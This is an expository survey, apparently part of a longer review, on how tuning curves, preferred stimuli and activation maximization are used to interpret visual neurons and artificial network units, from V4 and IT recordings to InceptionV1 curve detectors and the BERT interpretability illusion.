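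Real encoding models can have the same problem, because a layer usually has far more units than there are recorded images, so many sets of weights can fit equally well. Ren and Bashivan found that models with nearly the same overall accuracy often made very different predictions for individual images. At many V4 sites, features from the first layer of ResNet50 predicted responses to naturalistic pictures almost as well as features from the best layer, but later layers often did much better than the first on synthesized images. Responses to naturalistic pictures alone therefore could not show whether a site depended on simple or complex features.

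A model could predict every neural response correctly and still compute those responses differently from the brain. Most convolutional networks pass all visual information through a single chain of layers, whereas some signals in the brain bypass V1. Celeghin and colleagues report that after damage to V1, higher visual areas keep between 20% and 80% of their earlier activity. If the first layers of a standard network stopped working, the later layers would receive no information about the image. Experiments that only show images to an intact brain are unlikely to detect this difference.

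Such differences may not matter to someone who only wants to control a neuron. The most useful images for learning how the neuron works are those for which rival models make different predictions, and these images may not drive the neuron especially strongly.

### Predicted responses in the human brain

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they usually fit encoding models to functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across whole regions. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) introduced BrainDiVE, which uses the gradient of such a model to steer a diffusion model, much as EnergyDPS does. This produces a realistic image that the encoding model predicts will activate a chosen region.

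*Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used BrainDiVE with a newer encoding model to generate 200 images for each group of regions, and displayed the five with the highest predicted activation. These images showed the categories that earlier studies had linked to those regions. Because the same encoding model guided and ranked the images, the result shows that the model is consistent with earlier findings, but it does not show that the images would activate a brain more than photographs would.

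A diffusion model can also add a face that is not needed to raise the encoding model's predicted activity. For this reason, Bladon and Bent used no image generator when they optimized images for TRIBE v2, an encoding model from Meta. The model takes features from a video network and predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. Bladon and Bent searched for images that raised the predicted activity in a target region and lowered the average elsewhere, much like one-hot control in V4. They call their method prior-free, but it included a mild penalty, and the main experiments used only grey-scale images with no fine detail. These restrictions favour smooth pictures, though not faces in particular.

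One target was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. All five searches, each from a different random start, produced eyes, noses or other parts of faces. TRIBE v2 predicted an activity of 0.339 for the best image, 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a drawing of one and −0.020 for random noise. The first two scores give the fourfold advantage mentioned earlier, but Bladon and Bent did not measure activity in any brain.

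The ratio is also less exact than it sounds, because it rests on a single photograph and zero on this scale means roughly average activity, not no activity. Measured from the score for random noise, the ratio falls to about 3.6. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the score rose slightly to 0.343, and the search added a fine, tinted texture over the face. They attribute part of that score to the texture, which suggests that the model responds to patterns with no obvious connection to faces.

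Even within the model, the search did not always find an image that selectively activated its target area. The image optimized for V3, an area between V2 and V4, was predicted to activate V4 (0.251) more than V3 (0.179). Bladon and Bent suggest showing the optimized images to people as a next step. Until someone does so in a scanner, the fourfold figure deserves less trust than TRIBE v2's predictions for ordinary videos, since the V4 models were much less accurate for synthesized pictures than for naturalistic ones.

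## Tuning curves measured on artificial units

Researchers can measure a unit's tuning curve, as physiologists do with neurons, instead of searching for its preferred stimulus. They render images that differ in only one property, such as the orientation of a bar, and plot the unit's activation against that property. They need to present each image only once, and can use the same images for every unit in the network.

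In a search, the gradient determines what the image will show, and the researcher interprets it afterwards. In a tuning experiment, the researcher chooses the question in advance and also sees which stimuli produce weak responses or none. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, explains that physiologists usually take a peak in the curve to mean that the cell is selective for the tested property, and a flat curve to mean that the cell carries no information about it. The review adds that working backwards from responses to complex images is harder because it requires building an encoding model and then analyzing it.

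### Two units with the same optimized image

Suppose activation maximization produces the same picture for two units, an arch with a radius of 60 pixels. A researcher then renders plain curves, changes their orientation and radius one at a time, and records these activations:

| Rendered stimulus | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Arch, radius 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Arch turned by 20 degrees | 6 | 6 |
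| Arch turned by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 |
| Arch turned by 180 degrees (a bowl) | 0 | 9 |
| Arch, radius 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Arch, radius 120 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Straight horizontal line | 3 | 9 |

The optimized picture is correct for both units, since both respond most to the arch, but only unit A's response depends much on the bend. Unit B responds almost as strongly to a straight line or a bowl, so it is closer to a line detector with a slight preference for arches. Doubling the radius changes the response of either unit much less than a 45-degree rotation does, which one picture can't show.

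### V4 shapes shown to AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet with the closed shapes that Pasupathy and Connor had shown to V4 neurons. The set had 51 outlines at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 images. The shapes were white on black, and the largest circle was 32 pixels across in an image 227 pixels wide. Because a convolutional layer repeats each filter across the image, Pospisil and colleagues tested only the copy at the centre, which left 22,096 distinct units.

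They described each unit with a model that physiologists had developed for V4. The model gives every piece of an outline two numbers. One is its curvature c, from −1 for a sharp notch to 1 for a sharp point, and the other is its direction a from the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

R = k · max [exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)]

The expression in brackets multiplies two tuning curves, one for curvature and one for direction. μ_c and μ_a are the unit's preferred curvature and direction, σ_c and σ_a set the widths of the curves, and k sets the scale. The maximum is over all pieces of the outline, so the result depends only on the piece that best matches the unit's preferred values.

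Unit 113 in the second layer, for example, preferred a sharp point at the upper left, and its σ_a was 23 degrees. If a shape's only sharp point is 45 degrees away from that position, the predicted response falls to about 15% of its maximum. The predictions for this unit correlated with its responses at 0.78.

Pospisil and colleagues set no threshold for a good fit, so they give no single figure for the share of units that resemble V4 neurons. They excluded units that responded to too few shapes (13% of all units responded to none). In every layer from the second onwards, the remaining units had a somewhat higher median correlation than the 109 V4 neurons, whose median was 0.48. More than half of these units in each layer therefore fit the model at least as well as a typical V4 neuron. That is a modest standard, because a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in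 responses.

Two controls suggest that the fits are real. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model cannot fit arbitrary data. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none matched the best units in the trained network. So training to recognize objects contributed to the tuning, although the objects' outlines were not labeled during training.

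Noise in the spike counts lowers the V4 neurons' correlations, so the uncorrected comparison favours the network. After correction for this noise, the V4 neurons had a higher median correlation than any layer of AlexNet.

V4 neurons also tend to keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field, but unit 113 did not. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to those at the centre. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers typically matched or approached V4 in this respect. The best unit on both tests was in the seventh layer and preferred a notch near the top of a shape. The photographs that produced its strongest responses showed starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears.

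Pospisil and colleagues also used single AlexNet units to predict the V4 neurons' responses directly. The curvature model was the better predictor for 56 of the 109 neurons, and the best AlexNet unit was better for the other 53. The difference was significant for only 21 neurons, split almost evenly between the two.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-studied tuning curves in an artificial network come from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined ten channels in one of its early layers in *Curve Detectors* (2020). Images optimized to activate these channels showed curves, with a different orientation for each channel. Curves still appeared when the optimization also rewarded variety among the images.

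The researchers measured the tuning by rendering curves across a range of orientations and radii and recording the activation for every combination. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The most effective drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the optimized image. The channels responded to a wide range of radii and were largely insensitive to colour and brightness.

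The units even responded somewhat to straight edges at the right orientation, so they might have been responding to any shape with that orientation. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues rendered angles made of two straight lines, and then shapes that changed gradually from an angle to a smooth arc. The strongest response rose with each step towards the arc, as it would for a real curve detector.

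Rendered curves lack the texture and lighting of photographs, so the researchers also rotated photographs that activated a channel strongly. The activation fell off in a bell-shaped curve, and as one channel stopped responding, the channel for the next orientation started to respond.

Dataset examples mostly agreed with these results. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated the channel he was studying. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and weaker ones often came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation tended to inhibit the channel.

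Many images he had classed as unrelated also activated the channel weakly, and some of these contained subtle curves. When the researchers weighted images by activation and by how often such activations occur, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the channel's total output. They attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and misfires. This is plausible, but such a large remainder makes it hard to rule out a weak secondary function.

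The network's weights provide a further check that is rarely possible in the brain. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that these channels receive much of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The strong positive weights from an earlier detector with the same orientation are arranged along a curve. For *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same scheme. Its detectors responded to rendered curves much as the originals did, over a range of orientations and radii. Comparing the tuning curves thus tested the researchers' explanation of the weights.

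The optimized images also contained a fringe of short lines at right angles to the curve, which the rendered curves lacked. The researchers call this "combing" and don't know why it occurs. Plain curves that vary only in orientation and radius could not have revealed it. Optimization can therefore suggest properties for a tuning experiment to test.

### How a tuning curve can mislead

A clear tuning curve does not prove that the experimenter chose the right property. The curvature model fits the responses of unit 113 in AlexNet well, but the photographs that activate it most strongly contain lines at one orientation, whether or not the lines belong to an object's outline. The unit responds to shapes with a point at the upper left because long edges lead up to the point.

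A channel in a later layer of InceptionV1 shows a similar problem. When tested with rendered curves, it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also, puzzlingly, responds at two other angles. Dataset examples show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it is better described as a detector for tilted circles.

Rendered shapes can also be very different from the training images. For the ten units per layer that most resembled V4 neurons, Pospisil and colleagues compared the strongest responses to 50,000 photographs and to the 362 shapes. The strongest response to a photograph was about twice as large in layers two to four, four to five times as large in layers six and seven, and more than eight times as large in the last layer. The larger number of photographs favours them in every layer, so it doesn't explain why the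 gap grows. Units near the output probably need colour, texture and context as well as shape to respond strongly. The tuning experiment covers only the lower part of these units' response range.

The drawings of curves had the opposite problem, since they produced activations far above the average for photographs. In places, a barely visible change in orientation or radius also changed the activation by several standard deviations. Widely spaced measurements can miss such jumps.

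Tuning to one property may also depend on the others. InceptionV1's curve detectors accept a wider range of orientations when the curve is tight, because a tight curve itself contains more orientations. (A full circle contains all of them.) Unit A from the earlier example might behave in the same way:

| Turn from preferred orientation | Radius 60 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 10 | 7 |
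| 20 degrees | 6 | 6 |
| 45 degrees | 1 | 4 |

Multiplying the two separate curves does not predict the unit's response when orientation and radius both change. Turning the arch by 45 degrees leaves 10% of the response, and halving the radius leaves 70%, so multiplying them predicts 7%, an activation of 0.7. The actual activation is 4, which a researcher would find only by varying orientation and radius together.

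Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, found that size preference depended on shape for most units in the last layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. He showed the units several shapes at three sizes. Many units ranked the shapes similarly at each size, but only a small minority preferred the same size for every shape, as a published example neuron from IT did. Most of these units could therefore be described as preferring large objects only for certain objects.

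Tripp also rotated objects and found that the units' tuning curves often had several peaks, while those of IT neurons typically have one. A single preferred orientation is a poor summary of a unit with several peaks.

### Gratings in vision transformers

Artificial units make it practical to vary several stimulus properties together. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers, including DINOv3 and OpenCLIP, on 720 gratings covering every combination of 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions. They studied both the networks' own units and sparse-autoencoder features, averaging each one's activation over all image patches.

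For each unit, Mohan and colleagues combined the four stripe positions and kept whichever of the five stripe widths gave the sharpest orientation preference. Choosing the best of five makes an unselective unit more likely to look selective by chance, so they repeated the same choice on many shuffles of the orientation labels. They counted a unit as selective only if its preference was sharper than at least 95% of the shuffled results.

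The selective features typically had tuning curves with a half-width of 15 to 40 degrees, measured from the peak to the point where the response has fallen by half. Neurons in V1 have similar widths, such as the half-width of about 17 degrees for the cat cell whose tuning curve Dayan and Abbott fitted. The similarity is notable because a transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first layer, whereas a V1 cell receives signals from a small region.

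How a network was trained affected its orientation tuning more than its size did. In a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, many features remained selective even in the deepest layers, while in AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of its input, selectivity faded early. Mohan and colleagues also followed one OpenCLIP model through training and found that the share of selective units rose in the early and middle layers and fell in the deep ones.

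A tuning curve that uses only the best stripe width shows each unit at its most selective, but *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which measures tuning in digital twins of mouse V1, averages over stripe widths and positions before plotting orientation. Suppose a unit responds to vertical and horizontal stripes with activations of 10 and 0 at one width, and 5 and 5 at the other four. The first method gives 10 and 0, while the second gives 6 and 4. Both are correct, but readers comparing tuning widths across studies need to know which method each study used.

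Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that gratings do not capture how these networks process orientation in natural images.

### Curves and sunlight

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 leave gaps at some orientations, where none of them responds strongly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and repeated the experiment with rendered curves. Some of the resulting features matched the known detectors, and others filled several of the gaps. The network therefore held information about those orientations in combinations of units, which testing units one at a time would have missed.

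In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped directions into blocks. One block of 16 directions responded to rendered curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop, and three simple periodic patterns accounted for 89% of its variation. On this view, each detector's tuning curve describes one part of a loop that many units share. Fel and colleagues cite reports of similar periodic patterns in language models that perform modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face.

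They also tested DINOv3 on images that are closer to photographs than white shapes on black are, while still controlling the lighting exactly. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models with a simulated sun moving around them at different heights, and recorded a block that seemed to respond to lighting. At each height, the block's activity rose and fell with the brightness of the scene. But moving the sun changes the shadows as well as the brightness, so testing whether the block responds to brightness alone would require images that change one without the other.

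## Maximal response and typical function

A tuning curve covers many stimuli, yet people usually name a cell after the one at the peak. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, criticize this habit, which they find even in the term "preferred stimulus". In their view, the strongest response is not a reliable guide to what a neuron contributes to a population. The criticism amounts to a short argument:

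1. What a cell contributes depends on its responses to the stimuli it usually meets.
2. The stimulus that drives it hardest is a single, rare point among the possible stimuli.
3. Therefore, the maximum alone does not show what the cell contributes.

### Rare stimuli and sparse cells

The first premise holds for most cells, but some rare stimuli matter a lot. A cell that fires only at the sight of a snake might stay quiet for weeks and still be valuable. A cell's contribution also depends on what later cells do with its signal. Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, rated sets of tuning curves by the motor responses that later stages could build from them. The best set could contain peaked curves or curves that only rise or fall, depending on those responses.

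Whether the second premise is true depends on which stimuli are allowed. If only orientation varies, the preferred stimulus may be as common as any other, but if every image is allowed, the preferred stimulus will almost certainly never occur outside the experiment. For example, Xiao and Kreiman's image for the goldfish unit activated it far more than any photograph in ImageNet did.

Defenders of preferred stimuli can reply that many cells are sparse, meaning nearly silent unless a stimulus is close to the optimum. Stimuli near the peak then account for almost all of the cell's activity, so describing the peak comes close to describing the cell. This is a good reply for sparse cells, but how well it defends preferred stimuli in general depends on how many cells are sparse.

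Researchers use "sparseness" in two senses, and the reply depends on only one of them. Lifetime sparseness describes one neuron's responses across many stimuli, while population sparseness describes many neurons' responses to one stimulus. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) showed in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* that population sparseness can occur without lifetime sparseness. Suppose four neurons fire at 1, 1, 2 and 20 spikes per second whatever the image. The fourth always produces most of the spikes, so the population looks sparse, but none of the neurons is selective.

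To detect this, Lehky and colleagues correlated the population's responses to different stimuli. The average correlation is 0 if each stimulus activates an unrelated set of cells, and 1 in the example with four neurons. In recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In one monkey's V1, a neuron's average response to gratings predicted its average response to natural images almost perfectly. Some of these cells may still have been sparse, but population sparseness is poor evidence of this.

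*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* measured lifetime sparseness in macaque V1 and V4 using the skewness of each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs, as predicted by digital twins. Skewness is high when a few images drive the neuron far more than the rest, and it varied continuously across neurons. Using a cutoff of 2, the value for an exponential distribution, the study classed 315 of 443 V1 neurons and 168 of 205 V4 neurons as non-sparse.

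By this measure, the reply applies to fewer than a third of the V1 neurons and fewer than a fifth of those in V4. The shares depend on the threshold, and the V4 analysis excluded almost half of the recorded neurons because the models predicted their responses poorly.

### Information about small changes

A neuron helps an animal tell two similar stimuli apart if its spike counts for them differ by more than the noise. Fisher information measures this for very small differences. For a neuron with Poisson noise it is

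J(s) = T · f′(s)² / f(s)

where s is the stimulus, f is the average firing rate, f′ is the slope of the tuning curve and T is the counting time. A steeper slope separates the spike counts. A higher rate makes them noisier, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean.

Take a neuron with a Gaussian tuning curve for orientation, a peak of 50 spikes per second, a width σ of 20 degrees and no baseline firing. If s is the angle from the preferred orientation, then f(s) = 50 · exp(−s²/2σ²), and the slope is −s · f(s)/σ². Substituting these into the formula gives

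J(s) = 50T · (s²/σ⁴) · exp(−s²/2σ²)

The information is zero at the peak, where s = 0. Setting its derivative to zero gives s² = 2σ², so with σ = 20 degrees, the information is greatest about 28 degrees on either side of the peak.

| Angle from preferred orientation | Firing rate (spikes per second) | Steepness (spikes per second per degree) | Information in one second (per square degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
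| 0° | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 44 | 1.10 | 0.028 |
| 20° | 30 | 1.52 | 0.076 |
| 28° | 18 | 1.30 | 0.092 |
| 40° | 7 | 0.68 | 0.068 |

The curve is steepest at 20 degrees, but the information peaks further out because the noise falls with the firing rate. If the neuron had a baseline of 5 spikes per second, the noise would fall less and the information would peak at about 26 degrees.

The quantity 1/√J is a lower limit on the standard deviation of any unbiased estimate of the stimulus. At 28 degrees, this limit is 3.3 degrees after one second of counting and 10.4 degrees after a tenth of a second. A single neuron may be less precise than this limit, and Yarrow and Seriès warn that Fisher information can then be misleading.

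This neuron is therefore least useful for fine discrimination at its preferred orientation. But Fisher information measures only sensitivity to tiny changes. Turning the stimulus 28 degrees from the peak lowers the firing rate from 50 to 18, which is easy to detect.

### Noise and the best-encoded stimulus

Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, used a measure that includes large differences as well as small ones. It is based on how much a response narrows down the stimulus. With 16 equally likely orientations, the uncertainty is 4 bits. A firing rate that only two of them could have produced leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it provides 3 bits of information. A low rate that eight of them could have produced provides only 1 bit. The information for a stimulus is the average over the responses it evokes, and the best-encoded stimulus has the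 highest average.

The first test used a model neuron with a tuning width of 30 degrees. When noise was low, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak. When the noise was four times as large, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak. With little noise, a medium firing rate identifies the stimulus closely. With more noise, a medium rate could come from a weak stimulus when noise raises the response or a strong one when noise lowers it, while a very high rate still indicates a stimulus near the peak.

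Butts and Goldman then used measurements from real neurons. A V1 cell with average properties, which fired about 39 spikes at its preferred orientation, encoded that orientation best. A cell with three times the firing rate, and so relatively less noise, encoded orientations on the slopes of its tuning curve slightly better than the one at the peak. A wind-sensitive neuron in the cricket best encoded directions 67 degrees from its peak, but not when they tripled the noise.

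The cricket has four such neurons. When Butts and Goldman calculated what one of them adds to the other three, the direction it encoded best moved to the peak of its tuning curve only when the noise was five times the measured level. Several neurons together average out some of the noise, so slopes matter more in larger populations.

Whether the slope or the peak is best also depends on the task. The slope is best at every noise level tested when an animal has to distinguish two directions 6 degrees apart, but the peak is best when the directions are opposite. The criticism of preferred stimuli is therefore strongest for fine judgements based on many neurons and weakest for coarse judgements based on a few noisy ones.

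Yarrow and Seriès extended the analysis to tuning curves that rise to a plateau, as many do for sound intensity or the pressure of a touch. If the plateau is broad and the neuron is noisy, the stimuli that drive the neuron least can be the best encoded. Fewer stimuli produce low spike counts than high ones, so a low count can be more informative.

### Ramp-shaped tuning to faces

Some face-selective cells in macaque IT seem to have tuning curves that keep rising. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces as points in a space of about 50 dimensions, which capture the positions of features such as the eyes and mouth and the appearance of the skin and other surfaces. They reported that a cell's response rises in a straight line along one direction in this space. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the rule as

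r = c · f + c₀

Here f lists the features of the face, c lists the cell's weights for them, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis.

Suppose faces vary in only two features, f₁ and f₂, measured from the average face, and a cell's response is 3f₁ + 4f₂ + 10. The average face, (0, 0), gives a response of 10. The face (0.6, 0.8) gives 15, and the face twice as far from average in the same direction, (1.2, 1.6), gives 20. The opposite face, (−0.6, −0.8), gives 5. The cell's axis runs through these four faces, and moving at right angles to it leaves the response unchanged, so a very different face, (1.4, 0.2), also gives 15. *Simple and complex cells revisited* contrasts this flat tuning with exemplar coding, in which a cell responds to one particular individual.

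The preferred stimulus of a cell like this is the most extreme face the experimenter allows, and a wider limit would produce a more extreme one. Most faces the animal sees fall in the middle of the cell's range, where both increases and decreases in firing carry information.

The maximum is still useful here. If the search limits only the distance from the average face, the face that produces the strongest response has features in the ratio 3 to 4, which is the direction of the axis. Someone who knew that the cell was linear could use this result to work out its relative responses to all other faces. But the search would find the same face if the cell responded only to faces very close to that one.

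Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim that Chang and Tsao's study "cracked the code" for recognizing individual faces. They point out that population coding was an old proposal and that the rival idea of one neuron per face had never had serious support. They object to the study's claimed novelty and importance more than to the ramps it measured.

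Other recordings raise a more direct problem. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports cells whose responses depended strongly on one part of the face, such as the eyes of one or two particular monkeys. In one example cell, the choice of eyes explained 38% of the variation in responses, and the choice of mouth explained 2%. Shi and colleagues found that the axis they fitted to a cell's responses to faces was unrelated to the axis for other objects. The two axes matched at first, but the face axis changed about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

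Training can also make tuning more ramp-like. Suzuki and Tanaka (2011), in *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, used nine animal-like objects in three groups of three. The shapes lay on the sides of a triangle in a space of shape parameters, with the most extreme object of each group at a corner. Two monkeys learned to tell the groups apart and, in a separate period, to tell the members of a group apart, which took three or four months.

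After the finer training, more IT cells responded most strongly to a corner object, and responses fell more consistently with distance from the corner. Suzuki and Tanaka compared recordings made during the same easy task, so the monkeys' immediate goal did not cause the difference. Simple exposure to the objects is also unlikely to explain it, because one monkey went through the two periods in reverse order. The change in responses fits the calculation above, since a ramp has no flat point like the one at the top of a peaked curve.

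### Bell-shaped and ramp-shaped curves

Wang and Ponce, whose paired searches compared two image generators, also measured tuning around the end of BigGAN searches. They ran 55 of these experiments in four monkeys. In each, they started from the final code z* and moved along 10 to 20 directions at right angles to one another, recording

r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

where G is the generator, v is a direction in the space of codes and α is the distance moved. They adjusted the steps so that the image changed by similar amounts in each direction. Of 1,088 directions, 445 changed the firing significantly.

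| Shape of the significant curves | After a successful search | After an unsuccessful search |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | 52% | 25% |
| Ramp | 12% | 36% |
| Neither | 36% | 39% |

The range of stimuli tested can produce this difference. If an experimenter tests the earlier neuron, which has a tuning width of 20 degrees, from −30 to 30 degrees, its firing rate rises from 16 to 50 and falls back to 16, forming a bell. If the tests run from 10 to 40 degrees, the rate falls from 44 to 7, which looks like a ramp. A successful search ends near a peak, so measurements around that point cover both sides, but an unsuccessful search may end on a slope, where nearby measurements can look like a ramp.

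The locations of the peaks support this explanation, since they clustered near the starting image after successful searches and were more spread out after unsuccessful ones. But Wang and Ponce could not choose which searches would succeed. Sites where the search failed may have been noisier, or may have responded to features that BigGAN renders poorly, and either could change the measured shape.

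The results therefore show that a ramp can be one side of a bell, but not that this is true of the ramps in face cells. Some ramps remained even after successful searches. A ramp can also be mistaken for a bell. If a generator distorts the picture when an experimenter pushes a feature too far, the response may drop, creating a peak that a better generator would remove.

### Images that lower a neuron's response

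The non-sparse neurons in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* tended to fire even when the monkey saw a plain grey screen, so their firing could fall as well as rise. To find the images that excited each neuron most and least, the researchers ranked the photographs by predicted response and also followed the digital twin's gradient in both directions.

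The images that most excited V1 neurons showed edges and gratings, as expected. The images that excited them least also had a clear structure, but differed from a neuron's preferred pattern in orientation, stripe width, position or texture, often in several of these. In V4, both kinds of image showed more complicated curves, textures and combinations of colours.

To test whether this structure was real, the researchers used DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. For each neuron, they took the ten computer-rendered scenes with the strongest predicted responses and the ten with the weakest, and compared each set with random scenes. The weakest scenes resembled one another more than they resembled random ones, by about the same margin as the strongest did. Both sets showed this greater similarity for all 168 non-sparse V4 neurons. In V1, the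 strongest scenes showed it for 293 of 315 neurons and the weakest for 281.

The images that activated a simulated complex cell least had nothing in common, because any picture without the right grating leaves such a cell silent. The least activating images for a simulated simple cell did have structure, but they were versions of its preferred grating with the stripes shifted. Neither model accounts for the results from the monkeys.

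Most of these results rest on the digital twins' predictions, but the researchers also had recorded responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. For each neuron, they checked the recorded response to the image that the model ranked lowest. In non-sparse neurons, this response was usually below baseline, but in sparse neurons its rank was close to random, since those neurons barely responded to nearly all images and there was little to predict.

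Earlier experiments had confirmed the most exciting images in living animals, but few had tested the least exciting ones. Images with equal energy can also differ in effective contrast for a nonlinear cell, so some of the least exciting images may simply have had less contrast that the neuron could respond to.

The researchers next scored about 200,000 rendered scenes by their similarity to the image that activated a neuron most and to the image that activated it least. For non-sparse V4 neurons, these two scores together explained 23% of the variation in predicted responses on average. This fell to 4% when random images replaced both reference images, and it also fell when only one was replaced. For sparse neurons, only similarity to the most activating image helped predict responses. Two images therefore describe most V4 neurons better than one, though they leave more than three quarters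 of the variation unexplained.

An information measure like Butts and Goldman's shows how much more a cell can convey by firing both above and below its baseline. A noiseless sparse cell that fires to 1% of images would supply 6.6 bits when it fires but only 0.01 bits when it is silent, for an average of 0.08 bits per image. A noiseless cell that divides images equally into high, baseline and low responses would supply 1.6 bits per image. It would also fire many more spikes, which use energy.

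The study found the same pattern in three visual areas of the mouse, and images that excited one neuron often suppressed others. It found no consistent relationship between a neuron's most and least exciting images, so knowing the most exciting image is not enough to work out the least exciting one.

### Stimuli that give the same response

Experimenters can avoid extremes by mapping an iso-response surface, the set of stimuli that produce one chosen response. In *The iso-response method*, Gollisch and Herz (2012) explain that this separates how a neuron combines its inputs from how it turns the result into spikes.

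Suppose two auditory neurons respond to a pair of tones with amplitudes s₁ and s₂. The first responds with (s₁ + s₂)² and the second with s₁² + s₂². If only one tone plays, the two neurons respond identically. For example, an amplitude of 2 gives a response of 4 in both. If each tone has its own volume limit, the neurons also have the same preferred stimulus, which is both tones at full volume.

Both neurons reach a response of 4 with a single tone of amplitude 2. With two equal tones, the first neuron needs an amplitude of 1 for each, while the second needs 1.41. Plotted with s₁ and s₂ as axes, the stimuli that give this response lie on a straight line for the first neuron and on a circle for the second. The first neuron's response depends on total amplitude, and the second's depends on energy. A firing threshold or a ceiling on the rate would not change these shapes, because it affects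 every stimulus on the same curve equally.

To find the curve, a computer fixes the ratio of the two tones and raises their volume until the neuron gives the chosen response, then repeats this with other ratios. Starting each search from the previous answer saves time, but the computer then has to run the searches one after another. The method also reduces errors from tiring the cell, because it needs no very strong stimuli. Gollisch and Herz note that the chosen response could equally be the delay before the first spike.

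The experimenter still has to decide which inputs to combine. Two tones are an obvious choice for an auditory neuron, but no pair is as obvious for a neuron in IT, so the experiments in V4 and posterior IT used an image generator.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

For an artificial unit, researchers can also collect existing examples from the whole range of activations, which can reveal what they would miss by looking only at the strongest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model Google released in 2018. They treated each of the 768 numbers in the model's final summary of a sentence as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated each one most.

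In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each set seemed to have an obvious theme, and a researcher with only one collection would probably have accepted it as the neuron's function.

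The problem was general. Two people examined each neuron's ten top sentences, and both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random mixtures of neurons also gave patterns (27 of 33), about as often as single neurons did, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

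Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each collection covers only a small part of the language, and BERT represents the collections in separate regions, so the top sentences in one have little to do with those in another. Within each region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the edge tend to share a topic whatever the neuron measures. People also find patterns readily, and some annotators reported them almost three times as often as others.

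They also looked beyond the highest activations. They sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and counted how often common words appeared in each. If a word's frequency rises or falls steadily across the five groups, the neuron may track something related to that word. Within a single collection, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs, but it appeared for 23% to 30%. The trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. If the collections were independent, chance would produce fewer than one such pair in ten million.

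BERT's neurons therefore carried some consistent information that the top ten sentences did not show. It mostly involved common words such as "can", "is" and "are", so it was less striking than song titles. Word counts are also a crude test, since they miss anything that depends on word order or meaning.

Later work on language models has tried to avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word or piece of a word, which should behave more consistently than other neurons. Its examples came from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of those collections. This is a fairly weak check because two collections can share a topic. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. The survey *Interpretability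 in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) points to another form of selection, since the methods it reviewed examined only the most prominent neurons.

A mixed collection makes the top examples more varied, but they still show only the strongest responses. Multifaceted visualization has the same limitation because it tries to maximize a unit's activation in each of the several images it produces. A more thorough approach divides the activation range into bands, samples from each, and records how common each band is, much as Cammarata did with the 800 images for a curve detector.

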